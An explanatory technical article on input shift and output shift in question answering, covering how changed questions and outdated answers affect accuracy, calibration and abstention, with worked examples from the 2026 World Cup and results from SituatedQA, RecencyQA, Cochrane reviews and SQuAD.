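# Input shift and output shift in question answering: changed questions, changed answers, and how to detect and measure each

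## What are an input shift and an output shift?

In question answering, an input shift is a change in which questions people ask, and an output shift is a change in the correct answer to a question. Take the question "Which country holds the men's football World Cup?" On 18 July 2026 the correct answer was Argentina. Two days later it was Spain, which had beaten Argentina in the final on 19 July, according to PBS News' *PHOTOS* (2026). The question stayed the same but its answer changed, so this is an output shift. The final also gave people new things to ask, such as who scored the winning goal. If such questions become a larger share of what people ask, that is an input shift.

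Either change can make a question-answering system (a program that answers questions asked in ordinary language) perform worse after its training ends. A language model that finished training in June 2026 would have the wrong champion stored and no information about Torres's goal. The two failures need different repairs, because training a system on unfamiliar kinds of question does not correct an outdated fact, and correcting the fact does little to improve how the system handles unfamiliar kinds of question.

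### Two factors and four cases

Write q for a question and a for its correct answer. At any given date there is a joint distribution P(q,a): the probability that a user's next question is q and that its correct answer is a. It splits into two factors:

P(q,a) = P(q) P(a|q)

P(q) is the share of all questions that are q. P(a|q) is the probability that a is the correct answer when a user asks q, regardless of what the system replies. An input shift changes P(q) but not P(a|q), while an output shift changes P(a|q).

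An output shift can be a matter of degree. For most factual questions P(a|q) puts all its weight on one answer, but an ambiguous question spreads the weight over several. Before the 2026 men's final, the answer to "Who are the world football champions?" depended on whether the user meant the men's or the women's tournament. If four users in five meant the men's, P(Argentina|q) was 0.8 and P(Spain|q) was 0.2. Spain then won the final and became the first nation to hold both titles at the same time (FIFA, *Spain complete unprecedented global double*, 2026), so P(Spain|q) rose to 1.

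Each factor can change or stay the same, so there are four cases. The table uses a hypothetical system whose training data end in June 2026 and that people use in August. The answers are real, but the changes in how often people ask are invented.

| Case | Example question | How often people ask it | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither shift | Which country won the men's World Cup in 2010? | As before | Spain at both dates |
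| Input shift only | Which country won the Women's World Cup in 2023? | Much more, now that Spain holds both titles | Spain at both dates |
| Output shift only | Which country holds the men's World Cup? | As before | Argentina, then Spain |
| Both shifts | Who is the oldest coach to have won the men's World Cup? | Much more, after the record fell | Vicente del Bosque, then Luis de la Fuente |

The factors differ in whether a change for one question must affect others, which a table of single questions does not show. The shares in P(q) add up to one, so a surge of questions about coaches lowers the share of everything else. P(a|q) has no such constraint across questions, so an event can change one answer without changing a closely related one. When Lionel Messi played in the final, he extended his record to 34 World Cup matches. This changed the answer to "How many World Cup matches has Messi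 played?" but not to "Who has played the most World Cup matches?"

*Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) formally defines such changes in data that arrive over time. A change in P(a|q) is called "subconcept drift" if it affects only part of the input space and "full-concept drift" if it affects every input. Output shifts in question answering are subconcept drift, because the answers to many questions, such as who won in 2010, never change. The paper calls drift "pure" when only one of P(q) and P(a|q) changes, but it also includes looser definitions so that a single episode can count as drift in both. The looser definitions suit deployed systems, since a large news event tends to change both what people ask and some of the answers.

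Researchers disagree somewhat about whether a change in P(a|q) or in P(q) deserves more attention. Webb and colleagues cite Kelly and co-authors, who in 1999 ranked a change in P(a|q) as the most important because a model must be updated after it to stay accurate. They also cite Tsymbal, who argued in 2004 that P(q) matters too, because errors on a type of case do more harm when it becomes more frequent. The two positions are compatible, because a wrong answer to a question nobody asks does no harm until people start asking that question.

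### Where the line between the two comes from

The contrast between input and output distributions, as applied here to outdated answers, comes from *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts* (Zhang and Choi, 2023). Zhang and Choi studied what happens when a system trained on past data has to answer questions about the present. They observed that recent datasets built for this purpose concentrated on new events, with questions such as "How much was the deal between Elon Musk and Twitter worth?" Nobody could have asked this before there was a deal, and the answer need not have changed since. They classed such questions as a shift in the input distribution and instead studied the shift in the output distribution, in which an old question gets a new answer. For example, the answer to "Where are the next Summer Olympics?" was Beijing in 2006 and London in 2010.

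Earlier work had taught systems to withhold an answer when a question did not seem to come from the distribution they were trained on. Zhang and Choi called that problem orthogonal to theirs and the two remedies complementary. They argued this from definitions, and their paper contains no experiment that combines the remedies. The logic is sound as far as it goes, because a question worded exactly like one in the training data gives a detector nothing unfamiliar to pick up, however old the stored answer is. But the two shifts do not always occur independently, since a single event can cause both, as one football match did.

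Input shift and output shift are hardest to tell apart for questions about new events. In June 2026, "Who scored the winning goal in the 2026 final?" had no correct answer, so one cannot say whether its answer has since changed. Chen and Xia (2026) explain the problem formally in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*. Data from the old distribution determine P(a|q) only for questions that distribution could produce. If the new distribution gives positive probability to other questions, the average change in P(a|q) over the new distribution can therefore take any value.

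Chen and Xia's repair is to compare neighbours. They match old inputs to new ones by entropic optimal transport, a method that finds the cheapest overall pairing of two distributions, with a penalty that keeps the pairing spread out and makes it unique. Then they measure how far apart the answer distributions are within each pair and average over the pairs:

average over matched pairs (q₁, q₂) of W₁( P_old(a|q₁), P_new(a|q₂) )

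W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The formula pairs every question with itself and gives the ordinary measure of concept shift if the questions have the same distribution at both dates, each question has a single answer, and the penalty is set to zero.

Chen and Xia tried the method on enzyme data and two image collections, where similar inputs can usually be expected to have similar labels. That expectation is less reliable for factual questions. The nearest older neighbour of the question about the 2026 goal is probably the same question about an earlier final, whose answer is a different player. The formula would count that difference as a concept shift even though no fact had changed. Zhang and Choi's convention therefore seems better for question answering. Under it, an output shift concerns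 only questions that had a correct answer at both dates, and questions about new events count as input shifts.

### Two kinds of system and three dates

How a system goes out of date depends on where it gets its answers. A closed-book system answers from its parameters, the numerical weights set during training. Zhang and Choi used T5, a language model trained to answer questions without looking anything up. In a retrieval-based system, a retriever selects passages from a document collection, and a reader produces an answer from the question and those passages. Zhang and Choi's example of this kind was DPR, which searches a copy of Wikipedia. Current language models that retrieve from outside sources work the same way, an approach called retrieval-augmented generation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the ways to adapt a model to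 a distribution it was not trained on.

Zhang and Choi keep track of three dates:

- The training date, t_M, is when someone collected or annotated the training data. Where the data span a period, they use the date of the latest document.
- The evidence date, t_E, is when the documents that the system searches were written. A closed-book system has no evidence date.
- The query date, t_q, is when the user asks the question. The correct answer is the one that holds on this date.

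The time gap is t_q − t_M. (The paper defines it in words as the time between the two dates, but its printed formula reverses the subtraction, which would make the gap negative.) In the main experiments, t_M is 2018 and t_q is 2021, so the gap is three years. The document collection usually dates from 2018 too, but Zhang and Choi also swapped in a 2021 copy of Wikipedia.

Suppose a retrieval-based system has a training date of June 2026 and a user asks it in August who holds the World Cup. If its documents are also from June, both its parameters and its passages support the answer Argentina. If its documents are from August, the passages support Spain while the parameters still support Argentina, and only an experiment can show which answer the system gives.

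A single evidence date works for Wikipedia because its editors revise old articles. News articles mostly stay as written, so each article in a news archive has its own evidence date. When Zhang and Choi let a system choose between answers from an older and a newer collection, they measured the gap from the documents' date instead of the training date.

A benchmark's gold answers, the ones it counts as correct, also have a date, because each reflects the day annotators wrote it down. Zhang and Choi took gold answers for 2018 from NQ-Open, a collection of real search queries, and gold answers for 2021 from SituatedQA, for which annotators had answered a subset of the same questions again. A changed question has the same wording but a different correct answer at two such dates, as did 157 of the 322 questions in their test. The earlier answer is then a stale answer. An answer's fact duration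 is how long it stays correct. An evaluator using gold answers from late 2018 would mark "Spain" wrong today and give credit for "France".

### Confidence, calibration error and abstention

A system can limit the damage from wrong answers if it can identify the doubtful ones. A system's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer being correct. The probability that a language model gives to a string of words is a poor substitute because, as Yang and colleagues point out, it reflects how plausible the words are under the training data and may not bear on the task. Zhang and Choi therefore trained a separate calibrator for each of their systems. The calibrator is a small model that uses the system's likelihood for an answer and the system's internal encoding of the input to predict whether the answer is right.

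Calibration error measures the gap between a system's confidence and its accuracy. Zhang and Choi sort the answers by confidence and divide them into ten groups of equal size. In each group they take the absolute difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers, then average the ten differences. For example, a group of 100 answers with an average confidence of 0.8 has zero error if 80 are correct. If 30 of those correct answers become outdated, accuracy falls to 0.5 and the error rises to 0.3, even though the system has not changed. The measure is noisy in small tests. With 322 questions, each group has about 32 answers, and its accuracy has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points.

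AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a system's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A system can be well calibrated and still do poorly on this measure. For example, a system that is right half the time and always reports 0.5 has no calibration error, but its confidence is useless for identifying the incorrect answers.

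Abstention means declining to answer when confidence falls below a threshold. Raising the threshold normally makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more questions unanswered. A threshold chosen on data from one date may not give the intended accuracy later. To test this, Zhang and Choi set the threshold so that 55% of the answers above it are correct by the 2018 gold answers, then count how many answers above the same threshold are correct by the 2021 gold answers.

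### Rival names

Webb and colleagues complained in 2015 that the field's terminology was inconsistent, and it still is. Input shift is most often called "covariate shift", and older work on data streams also calls it "virtual concept drift". Output shift is usually called "concept shift", but also "real concept shift", "conditional shift" or "class drift". *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) uses "concept drift" for a concept shift in which P(a|q) depends explicitly on time, which fits answers that go out of date. Webb and colleagues use the phrase much more broadly. They define a concept as the whole joint distribution, so they count an input shift alone as concept drift.

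One can split the joint distribution of questions and answers as P(q)P(a|q) or as P(a)P(q|a), and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) presents both. Label shift, or prior probability shift, normally means that P(a) changes while P(q|a) stays fixed. This suits medical diagnosis, because more patients have influenza in an epidemic but influenza still produces the same symptoms. It suits question answering less well, because the answer "Spain" does not cause anyone to ask a particular question.

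A change in P(a) is also weak evidence that the answer to any question has changed. The overall frequency of an answer is the sum over all questions of P(q)P(a|q), so it can change because people ask different questions. The table below gives the percentage of users who ask each of three questions in June and in two imaginary versions of August. The answers to all three questions never change.

| Question | Answer | June | August, version A | August, version B |
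|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who won the men's World Cup in 2022? | Argentina | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Who won the men's World Cup in 2010? | Spain | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Who won the Women's World Cup in 2023? | Spain | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of questions whose answer is Spain | | 20 | 60 | 60 |

In both versions, an input shift alone triples P(Spain). In version A, the questions with the answer Spain are still split equally between 2010 and 2023, so P(q|a) stays fixed and the change is both a covariate shift and a label shift. In version B, the split changes from 1:1 to 1:5, so the change is only a covariate shift. The overlap between covariate shift and label shift helps explain why *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) calls the difference between them subtle. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) uses the term "mixed" covariate shift for covariate shift that also changes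 the overall frequency of labels.

P(a) can also stay the same during an output shift. Suppose users ask equally often which of two countries ranks first and which ranks second, and the countries trade places. Both answers change, but each country is still the correct answer half the time.

Some papers use "label shift" for the output shift itself. *To Adapt or to Annotate* (Dua, Strubell and colleagues, 2022) sorts the differences between collections of questions into no shift, label shift, covariate shift and full shift, and defines label shift as a change in P(answer|input) with the input distribution fixed. The conference version (Dua, Strubell and colleagues, 2023) renamed that case "concept shift" and kept the formula. Webb and colleagues similarly list "prior probability shift" as another name for a change in P(a|q). A reader who meets "label shift" or "prior probability shift" therefore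 has to check the formula to know which shift is meant.

The same formula can be used with different variables. Dua and colleagues count both the question and the passages as input, and they compare subject areas such as biomedicine and news instead of dates. The choice of input matters for retrieval-based systems. When Wikipedia's editors replace Argentina with Spain, the passages for an unchanged question change, and a reader model that takes the champion's name from the passage still answers correctly. This is a covariate shift if passages count as input, but an output shift under P(q)P(a|q), because the question is the same and its correct answer has changed. Using the question alone as input separates the state of the world from the state of the document collection, which a study of ageing answers needs to do. It assumes that the question doesn't state a date, since the answer to "Which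 country held the title on 18 July 2026?" will always be Argentina.

People who monitor deployed models often use "output distribution" in a second sense, for the model's own replies. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, defines "model drift" as a shift in a language model's output distribution without any update to its weights that the deploying team can see, and lists a provider changing the model without notice as one cause. Such drift can occur when the facts have not changed, whereas an output shift in Zhang and Choi's sense is a change in the facts, which may leave the replies as they were. A closed-book system unchanged since June 2026 will still answer "Argentina" with the same probability, so a monitor that compares its new and old replies to that question has no drift to detect.

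## Why does an unchanged question get a new answer, and how often?

Many questions leave out a date that their answer depends on. Someone who asks "Who is the president?" means the president at the moment of asking, so the implied date changes each time the question is asked. If f(q,t) is the correct answer to question q on date t, a system trained at t_M has at best learned f(q,t_M), while a user who asks on date t_q wants f(q,t_q). The stored answer is stale when the two differ. Stating the date in the question fixes t, so the correct answer no longer depends on when the user asks.

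Few users state the date they are asking about. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) found that about 5% of the questions in NQ-Open, the collection of search queries described above, contain a year. About 4% contain words such as "previously" or "last", but these don't identify a date, because who the previous president was also depends on when the question is asked.

When a question doesn't specify a date, annotators tend to write down the current answer rather than reject the question as ambiguous. They often do reject questions that leave out a place, such as "When was the last time states were created?", whose answer differs between Nigeria and the United States. Filtering for ambiguity therefore removes many place-dependent questions but leaves time-dependent ones in the dataset.

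### What makes an answer change

Four of the examples below come from *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025), which compares answers stored in older benchmarks with the correct answers in 2025. The basketball record comes from SituatedQA, the medical question from *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), and the provinces example from *ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's administrative reform.

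| Cause | Question | Earlier answer | Later answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| New office-holder | Who is the Attorney General for England and Wales? | Dominic Grieve | Richard Hermer (2025) |
| Broken record | Who made the most three-point shots in the NBA? | Reggie Miller (2005) | Ray Allen (2014) |
| Changed superlative | What is the largest economy in Africa? | Nigeria | South Africa (2025) |
| Running count | How many people live in the city that contains the district of Yau Ma Tei North? | 7.2 million | 7.4 million (2025) |
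| "Next" event | What city is the next Winter Olympics in? | Beijing | Milan (2025) |
| Revised medical finding | Does long-term antibiotic use help prevent recurrent urinary tract infections in children? | Not enough information (2011) | Supported (2019) |
| Changed law or boundary | How many provinces does Vietnam have? | 63 | 34 (from 1 July 2025) |

Some of these changes happen on dates known years ahead, such as the end of the current Games for the Olympics question, but an Attorney General can leave office on any day. The answer to a question about a record or superlative can change because of a rival. Reggie Miller lost the three-pointer record when Ray Allen passed him, although Miller's own total had not fallen. Miller has retired and cannot retake the record, but the old answer about Nigeria's economy would become correct again if it overtook South Africa's.

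For a running count, how often the answer changes depends on how precise it has to be. The population of Hong Kong, the city in the table, changes every day, but an answer rounded to the nearest 100,000 can stay correct for years.

Revised medical findings differ from the other causes because the fact itself may not have changed. Long-term antibiotics presumably had the same effect on children with repeated infections in 2011 as in 2019, but researchers had better evidence in 2019. For such questions, "correct" has to mean best supported by the evidence available on the date the question is asked.

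### Medical answers

Vladika and colleagues measured how often this happens with reviews from Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes systematic reviews, which gather and appraise the existing studies on one medical question. Cochrane updates many of them as new evidence appears. Vladika and colleagues took 16,501 reviews published between 2000 and January 2024. They had GPT-4o mini, a language model, turn each review's objectives into a question and its conclusions into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Of the questions, 1,535 had at least two successive reviews, and the verdict changed for 512 of these, or 33%. Two annotators then checked and corrected the labels of all 512.

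Of the 512 questions whose verdict changed, 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted", which is 22% of the changed questions and 7.5% of the 1,535. The rest moved into or out of "not enough information". The published counts of old and new verdicts show that 237 questions started there and 160 ended there, and no question can be in both groups because every verdict in the set changed. A system that repeats a stale medical answer will therefore be too cautious or too confident more often than it will contradict the current evidence.

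Other studies of Cochrane updates found fewer changes. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared the reviews available in 1998 with their 2002 versions. Of the 254 reviews updated in that time, 23 (9%) had changed the substance of their conclusion. In four of the 23, the reviewers had also changed the research question or the outcomes, so the new conclusion was not a new answer to the old question. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed reviews published in 2010 until June 2017. Among its 204 updated reviews with a pooled estimate for the main outcome, 8 (4%) changed their conclusion.

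Repeated updating explains only part of the gap between these figures and 33%. The 1,535 questions had an average of 2.85 reviews each, and so 1.85 updates. If each update had a 9% chance of changing the conclusion, at most about 16% of the questions would have changed. Selection probably explains some of the rest, since authors have more reason to return to a question when the evidence is changing. Using three verdicts may also widen the gap, because a small revision can move a borderline conclusion from one verdict to another.

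A review can also lag behind the evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) introduces a benchmark built from Cochrane conclusions and describes the reviews as re-evaluated every two years. That is Cochrane's policy, but French and colleagues found that 30% of reviews had gone four years without an update, and 57% of the 2010 reviews had still not been updated by June 2017. A benchmark that takes its gold answers from such reviews may therefore record a changed answer years after the evidence for it appeared.

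Medical advice can also change in its details while the verdict stays the same. After a change of dose, for example, the old answer still names the right drug. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, collected 1,709 revisions to recommendations in clinical guidelines and sorted them into 12 kinds. Additions were the most common (541), followed by changes to diagnosis (177), procedures (164), dose or schedule (152) and the strength or certainty of a recommendation (149). Some of the additions may not be output shifts, since a guideline that had no recommendation on a subject gave no earlier answer that could become outdated.

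### How SituatedQA found and dated the changes

SituatedQA (Zhang and Choi) starts with 8,972 English questions from four existing datasets: NQ-Open, WebQuestions, TyDi-QA and MS MARCO. Crowdworkers marked yes, maybe or no for whether each question's answer depends on the date. Zhang and Choi counted a question as time-dependent if at least two annotators said yes, and they discarded the 11% on which the labels were split or mostly "maybe". Agreement was fairly good, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

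The authors put the time-dependent share of NQ-Open at roughly 16.5%. The raw labels on the training questions, in percent, differ widely between sources:

| Source | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, answer in a paragraph | 11.1 | 15.6 | 73.3 |
| NQ-Open, answer in a table | 41.6 | 3.7 | 54.6 |
| WebQuestions | 29.9 | 10.4 | 59.9 |
| TyDi-QA (English) | 23.5 | 14.1 | 62.3 |
| MS MARCO | 13.6 | 26.4 | 60.0 |

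Questions answered by a Wikipedia table are time-dependent far more often than those answered in running text, probably because tables hold things like season results and lists of office-holders. Zhang and Choi oversampled such questions to find more changing answers, so the share of time-dependent questions in the finished dataset's three splits (28% to 36%) overstates the rate in the original sources. On the other hand, the figures in the "yes" column may be too low. Counting "maybe" as "yes" would nearly triple the MS MARCO figure, to 40%.

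People who talk to an AI assistant may ask time-dependent questions more often than these datasets suggest. Pletenev and colleagues collected factual questions that users had put to a chat assistant, and most had answers that change, so they added 1,449 synthetic questions with stable answers to balance the set. But they selected the user questions for variety, so the proportion with changing answers is not a reliable estimate of the proportion among all the questions users ask.

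A question counts as time-dependent if its answer differs between any two dates, however far apart, so the 16.5% rate is not the share of answers that go stale in a given year. Measuring how fast answers go stale also requires their fact durations, which SituatedQA obtained by building timelines for the time-dependent questions from NQ-Open. Crowdworkers searched a February 2021 copy of Wikipedia and wrote down the current answer, the previous answer, and the dates on which each began and ended. A second worker checked the results for the development and test questions.

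Each question has one completed duration, the time its previous answer held. These durations have a long tail, and a large proportion are close to one year, as one would expect if many of the questions are about annual events such as sports seasons and awards.

Asking one person for both answers avoids a serious source of error, because comparing gold answers written by different people in different years would count many changes that never happened. Where a timeline covered 2018, the year of the original NQ-Open answers, the new answer matched the original exactly only about 40% of the time. Zhang and Choi examined 50 of the mismatches and found that 70% involved an ambiguous question or two forms of the same answer, such as "Chamberlain, Wilt" and "Wilt Chamberlain". Inconsistencies in the original dataset caused 18%, and mistakes by the new annotators caused only 12%.

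### RecencyQA: twelve rates of change

Two answers per question are too few to show whether a question's answer changes at a steady pace. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) uses a separate label for this. Its dataset, RecencyQA, has 4,031 questions, each with a recency class, the expected time until the answer next changes. The twelve classes are an hour, a few hours, a day, a few days, a week, a few weeks, a month, a few months, a year, a few years, many years, and never.

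A question is stationary if its answer changes about equally often no matter when someone asks it. "When is the World Technology Summit held?" is stationary because its answer always changes once a year. "Who is leading the Olympic medal table?" is non-stationary because its answer can change within hours during the Games but stays the same between them.

Language models produced nearly all the labels. For each question, Piryani and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 13 times and took the most frequent class. They chose 13 so that one class would always come out ahead of the other eleven, but the number does not guarantee this, since two classes could receive six votes each. Three other models then voted on whether the question was stationary, and the authors compared the vote with the spread of Llama's 13 answers:

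- If all 13 answers agreed and the vote was "stationary", the question became stationary.
- If the 13 answers differed, the question became non-stationary, whatever the vote.
- If all 13 answers agreed but the vote was "non-stationary", the authors discarded the question.

This procedure left 2,910 stationary and 1,121 non-stationary questions. The second rule probably inflates the non-stationary group, because it treats Llama's uncertainty about a question as evidence that the answer's rate of change varies. If Llama answers "a few years" seven times and "many years" six times, the rule classifies the question as non-stationary even if its answer has always changed at the same slow pace.

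To check the labels, six graduate students annotated 240 questions, with three students per question. Each question came with a short invented context that Llama had written to fit the label. The students' majority choice matched the dataset's recency class 76% of the time and its stationarity label 78% of the time. The paper does not report how well the students agreed with one another.

The two agreement figures are not directly comparable. The sample was balanced across labels, so chance alone would produce about 8% agreement on the twelve recency classes but 50% on the two stationarity classes, which makes the stationarity labels the weaker of the two. Accepting a neighbouring class raised agreement on recency only from 76% to 81%, so in most mismatches the students were at least two classes away from the label. Language models given only the question did worse than the students, and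 the best of six reached 52%.

RecencyQA's class counts depend on how its questions were collected, so they are not rates among real user questions. RecencyQA took 453 questions from FreshQA, 1,280 from PATQA and 931 from SituatedQA, all benchmarks built to test knowledge that depends on time. (The paper gives the total as 2,988, but these three numbers add up to 2,664, which also fits the size of the final collection.) The PATQA share consists of exactly 40 questions for each type of relation, regardless of how often people ask about it. Llama wrote about 2,400 more questions and was instructed to make them time-sensitive. Generating twice as many questions about events would have changed the proportion of RecencyQA questions whose answers change within a month.

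### How staleness grows with the time gap

A worked example shows how durations translate into stale answers. Suppose that the answers to a set of time-dependent questions last four years on average, and that a change is equally likely on any day. The chance that an answer survives for g years is then e^(−g/4). After a time gap of two years, the share that has changed is

1 − e^(−2/4) = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%

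Suppose instead that every answer lasts exactly four years, like a fixed term of office without re-election, and that the training date falls at a random point in the term. On that date, 50% of answers have less than two years left and so will change within two years, although the average duration is the same.

Both results follow from one formula. Let μ be the mean duration and S(u) the share of answers that last longer than u years. If the training date is random, the share that has changed after a gap of g years is

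(1/μ) × ∫₀^g S(u) du

Since S(u) is at most 1, this share is at most g/μ. Fixed terms reach that limit until the first term ends, so no other pattern with the same mean goes stale faster. When durations vary, a random training date is more likely to fall within a long one than a short one, so the answers current on that date tend to last longer than average.

The formula applies to questions that share one distribution of answer durations. SituatedQA's long tail suggests a mixture of questions whose answers change quickly and questions whose answers change slowly, and the overall mean can mislead for such a mixture. The last column below assumes that answers last one year on average for half the questions and seven years for the other half, with changes occurring at random in both groups. The mean across questions is again four years.

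| Time gap | Random changes, mean 4 years | Fixed 4-year terms | Half with mean 1 year, half with mean 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 22% | 25% | 38% |
| 2 years | 39% | 50% | 56% |
| 4 years | 63% | 100% | 71% |
| 8 years | 86% | 100% | 84% |

In the mixture, answers to the fast-changing questions go out of date almost at once, and the total then grows slowly because the remaining answers change slowly. More of a system's answers would therefore go out of date in the first year after training than a single average rate suggests, and fewer would in later years.

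SituatedQA provides a rough check on the assumed mean of four years between changes. In a part of the test set that Zhang and Choi also used to test newer documents, 209 of 476 current answers (44%) had changed between the end of 2018 and February 2021. Random changes with a four-year mean predict 42% over the same period, so the assumption is realistic for these questions. But a mixture of durations with a longer mean would fit this single data point equally well, so it can't show which pattern of durations is right.

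The calculation counts every answer that has changed at least once, but some of those will have changed back. If two countries swap the title of largest economy at random, every four years on average, the chance of at least one swap within two years is 39%, but the chance that the title is in different hands after two years is (1 − e^(−1))/2, or 32%. The calculation also assumes a steady rate of change, which non-stationary questions don't have. An answer about the Olympic medal table might be out of date within an hour during the Games, while one stored just after they end stays correct for years.

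The share of all answers that are stale is the share of time-dependent answers that are stale, multiplied by the fraction of questions that are time-dependent. If that fraction is 16.5%, as in NQ-Open, and answers last four years on average, about 6.5% of all answers would be stale after two years. With the 30% found in WebQuestions, about 12% would be. Both figures weight every question in the dataset equally, but the share of users who get a stale answer depends on P(q). If people ask about the medal table mostly during the Games, when its leader changes fastest, they will get stale answers more often than they would if every question were asked equally often.

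## What does each shift do to accuracy and confidence?

When an answer changes, a system's score falls only if the system had the old answer right. If it had the old answer wrong, its answer will almost always still be wrong. An input shift lowers the score because the questions, or the texts that go with them, are unlike the training data. A single total score combines these two losses, but the shifts affect strong and weak systems differently and have different effects on confidence.

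### Unfamiliar text

The best-known measurement of an input shift in question answering predates chat assistants. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, a 2016 benchmark in which each question comes with a Wikipedia passage and the answer is a string of words from that passage. Each new set had roughly 8,000 to 10,000 questions about passages from one source: Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit posts, or Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. Crowdworkers wrote the questions under nearly the same instructions, interface and pay as for SQuAD, so the sets differed almost only in the source of the text.

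The passage must count as part of the question here because it determines the answer. According to one New York Times passage, Robert F. Kennedy's family had 11 children, and "11" remains the right answer whenever someone reads that passage.

Miller and colleagues ran more than 100 systems from SQuAD's public leaderboard on the new sets. They scored the systems mainly by F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives partial credit for words shared with the gold answer. Several of the researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each set.

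| Source of passages | Average drop in F1, systems | Drop in F1, humans | Slope of new score on old | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (new articles) | 1.5 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 3.8 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

The human scores suggest that the Reddit and Amazon questions are only slightly harder or more ambiguous than the originals, so most of the systems' drop in score came from unfamiliarity. It is less clear what was unfamiliar, because differences in answer type, sentence structure and the reasoning required each explained at most a small part of the drop.

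The last two columns describe a straight line fitted through the systems' old and new scores. R² is the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for, and its high values mean that a system's SQuAD score predicted its score on unfamiliar text very well. A slope above 1 means better systems lost less. On the Amazon set, a version of BiDAF, an older system, fell 21.0 points from 77.2, BERT-Large fell 11.9 from 92.7, and XLNet-123 fell 9.2 from 94.9. There were exceptions. For example, the original XLNet led the SQuAD ranking but lost nearly 10 points of F1 on the New York Times set, far more than similar systems. Training on more datasets did not reliably help. One system trained on six datasets did clearly better than the line predicts on Reddit and Amazon, but many others trained the same way did not.

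Newer, much larger language models also lose accuracy when only the input changes. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports ten such changes across five tasks, including typos, rephrased prompts and a switch of language. Accuracy fell in all ten, by 1 to 27 percentage points. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, it fell from 65% to 60% with different symbols for the options and to 55% with an added distractor.

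A model trained on a narrow set of tasks can lose all its accuracy when the tasks change. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) fine-tuned two language models on synthetic reasoning tasks until both scored 100%. On new combinations of the same operations, LLaMA3-8B scored 8.52% and Qwen3-14B scored 0.01%. On less familiar tasks, both scored zero. These results are weak evidence about general assistants, which are trained on a vast range of questions.

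The link between old and new scores has mostly held up. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as predictable enough to remove statistically before making any other comparison. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), a model's loss on familiar text predicted its loss on unfamiliar text (computer code) better than several measures of the model's internal geometry did. But the link is not always linear. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports piecewise-linear and V-shaped patterns, depending on the task, model size and length of training. In a V-shaped pattern, a higher score on familiar data goes with a lower score on unfamiliar data over part of the range.

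### The same questions three years later

Zhang and Choi scored T5 and DPR against the gold answers from 2018 and from 2021, which differ for 157 of the 322 questions. DPR used its 2018 copy of Wikipedia both times. T5's exact match, the share of replies identical to a gold answer, fell from 36.0% on the 2018 answers to 17.4% on the 2021 answers, and DPR's fell from 37.9% to 17.1%.

A simple model accounts for most of this. It assumes that answers go stale at random, regardless of whether the system had them right or how confident it was, and that no reply to a question whose answer has changed matches the new gold answers. Under these assumptions, 165/322, or 51%, of the correct replies would remain correct. The "expected" columns below are calculated the same way.

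| Measure | T5, 2018 | T5, expected | T5, 2021 | DPR, 2018 | DPR, expected | DPR, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match (%) | 36.0 | 18.4 | 17.4 | 37.9 | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| Accuracy above the abstention threshold (%) | 55.0 | 28.2 | 27.2 | 55.0 | 28.2 | 22.4 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Calibration error | 0.13 | – | 0.26 | 0.22 | – | 0.43 |

The second row matters most to users of a system that abstains. T5 and DPR still withheld the answers they were least sure of, but only 27% of the answers T5 showed and 22% of those DPR showed were correct according to the 2021 gold answers. The intended rate was 55%.

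The expected AUROC takes one more step. After the change, the incorrect replies are a mixture of old errors and stale answers. A reply that is still correct has higher confidence than an old error as often as before, which for T5 is 82% of the time. It has higher confidence than a stale answer only half the time, because in 2018 both were simply correct answers. Old errors would make up 78% of T5's incorrect replies, so its expected AUROC is

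0.78 × 0.82 + 0.22 × 0.5 ≈ 0.75

DPR did worse than expected on all three measures. This would happen if its highest-confidence answers, which were also most often correct, were more likely to change. With only 322 questions, the result could also be due to chance.

Calibration error behaves differently because it depends on confidence, which stayed the same. If accuracy falls or stays level in every confidence group, calibration error can rise by at most the overall fall in accuracy, and it rises by that much only if the system was already overconfident in every group. DPR's accuracy fell by 0.21 and its calibration error rose by 0.21, so it was probably overconfident in every group in 2018. T5's accuracy fell by 0.19 but its calibration error rose by only about 0.13, so it was probably underconfident in some groups in 2018. In those groups, a fall in accuracy at first brings accuracy closer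 to confidence.

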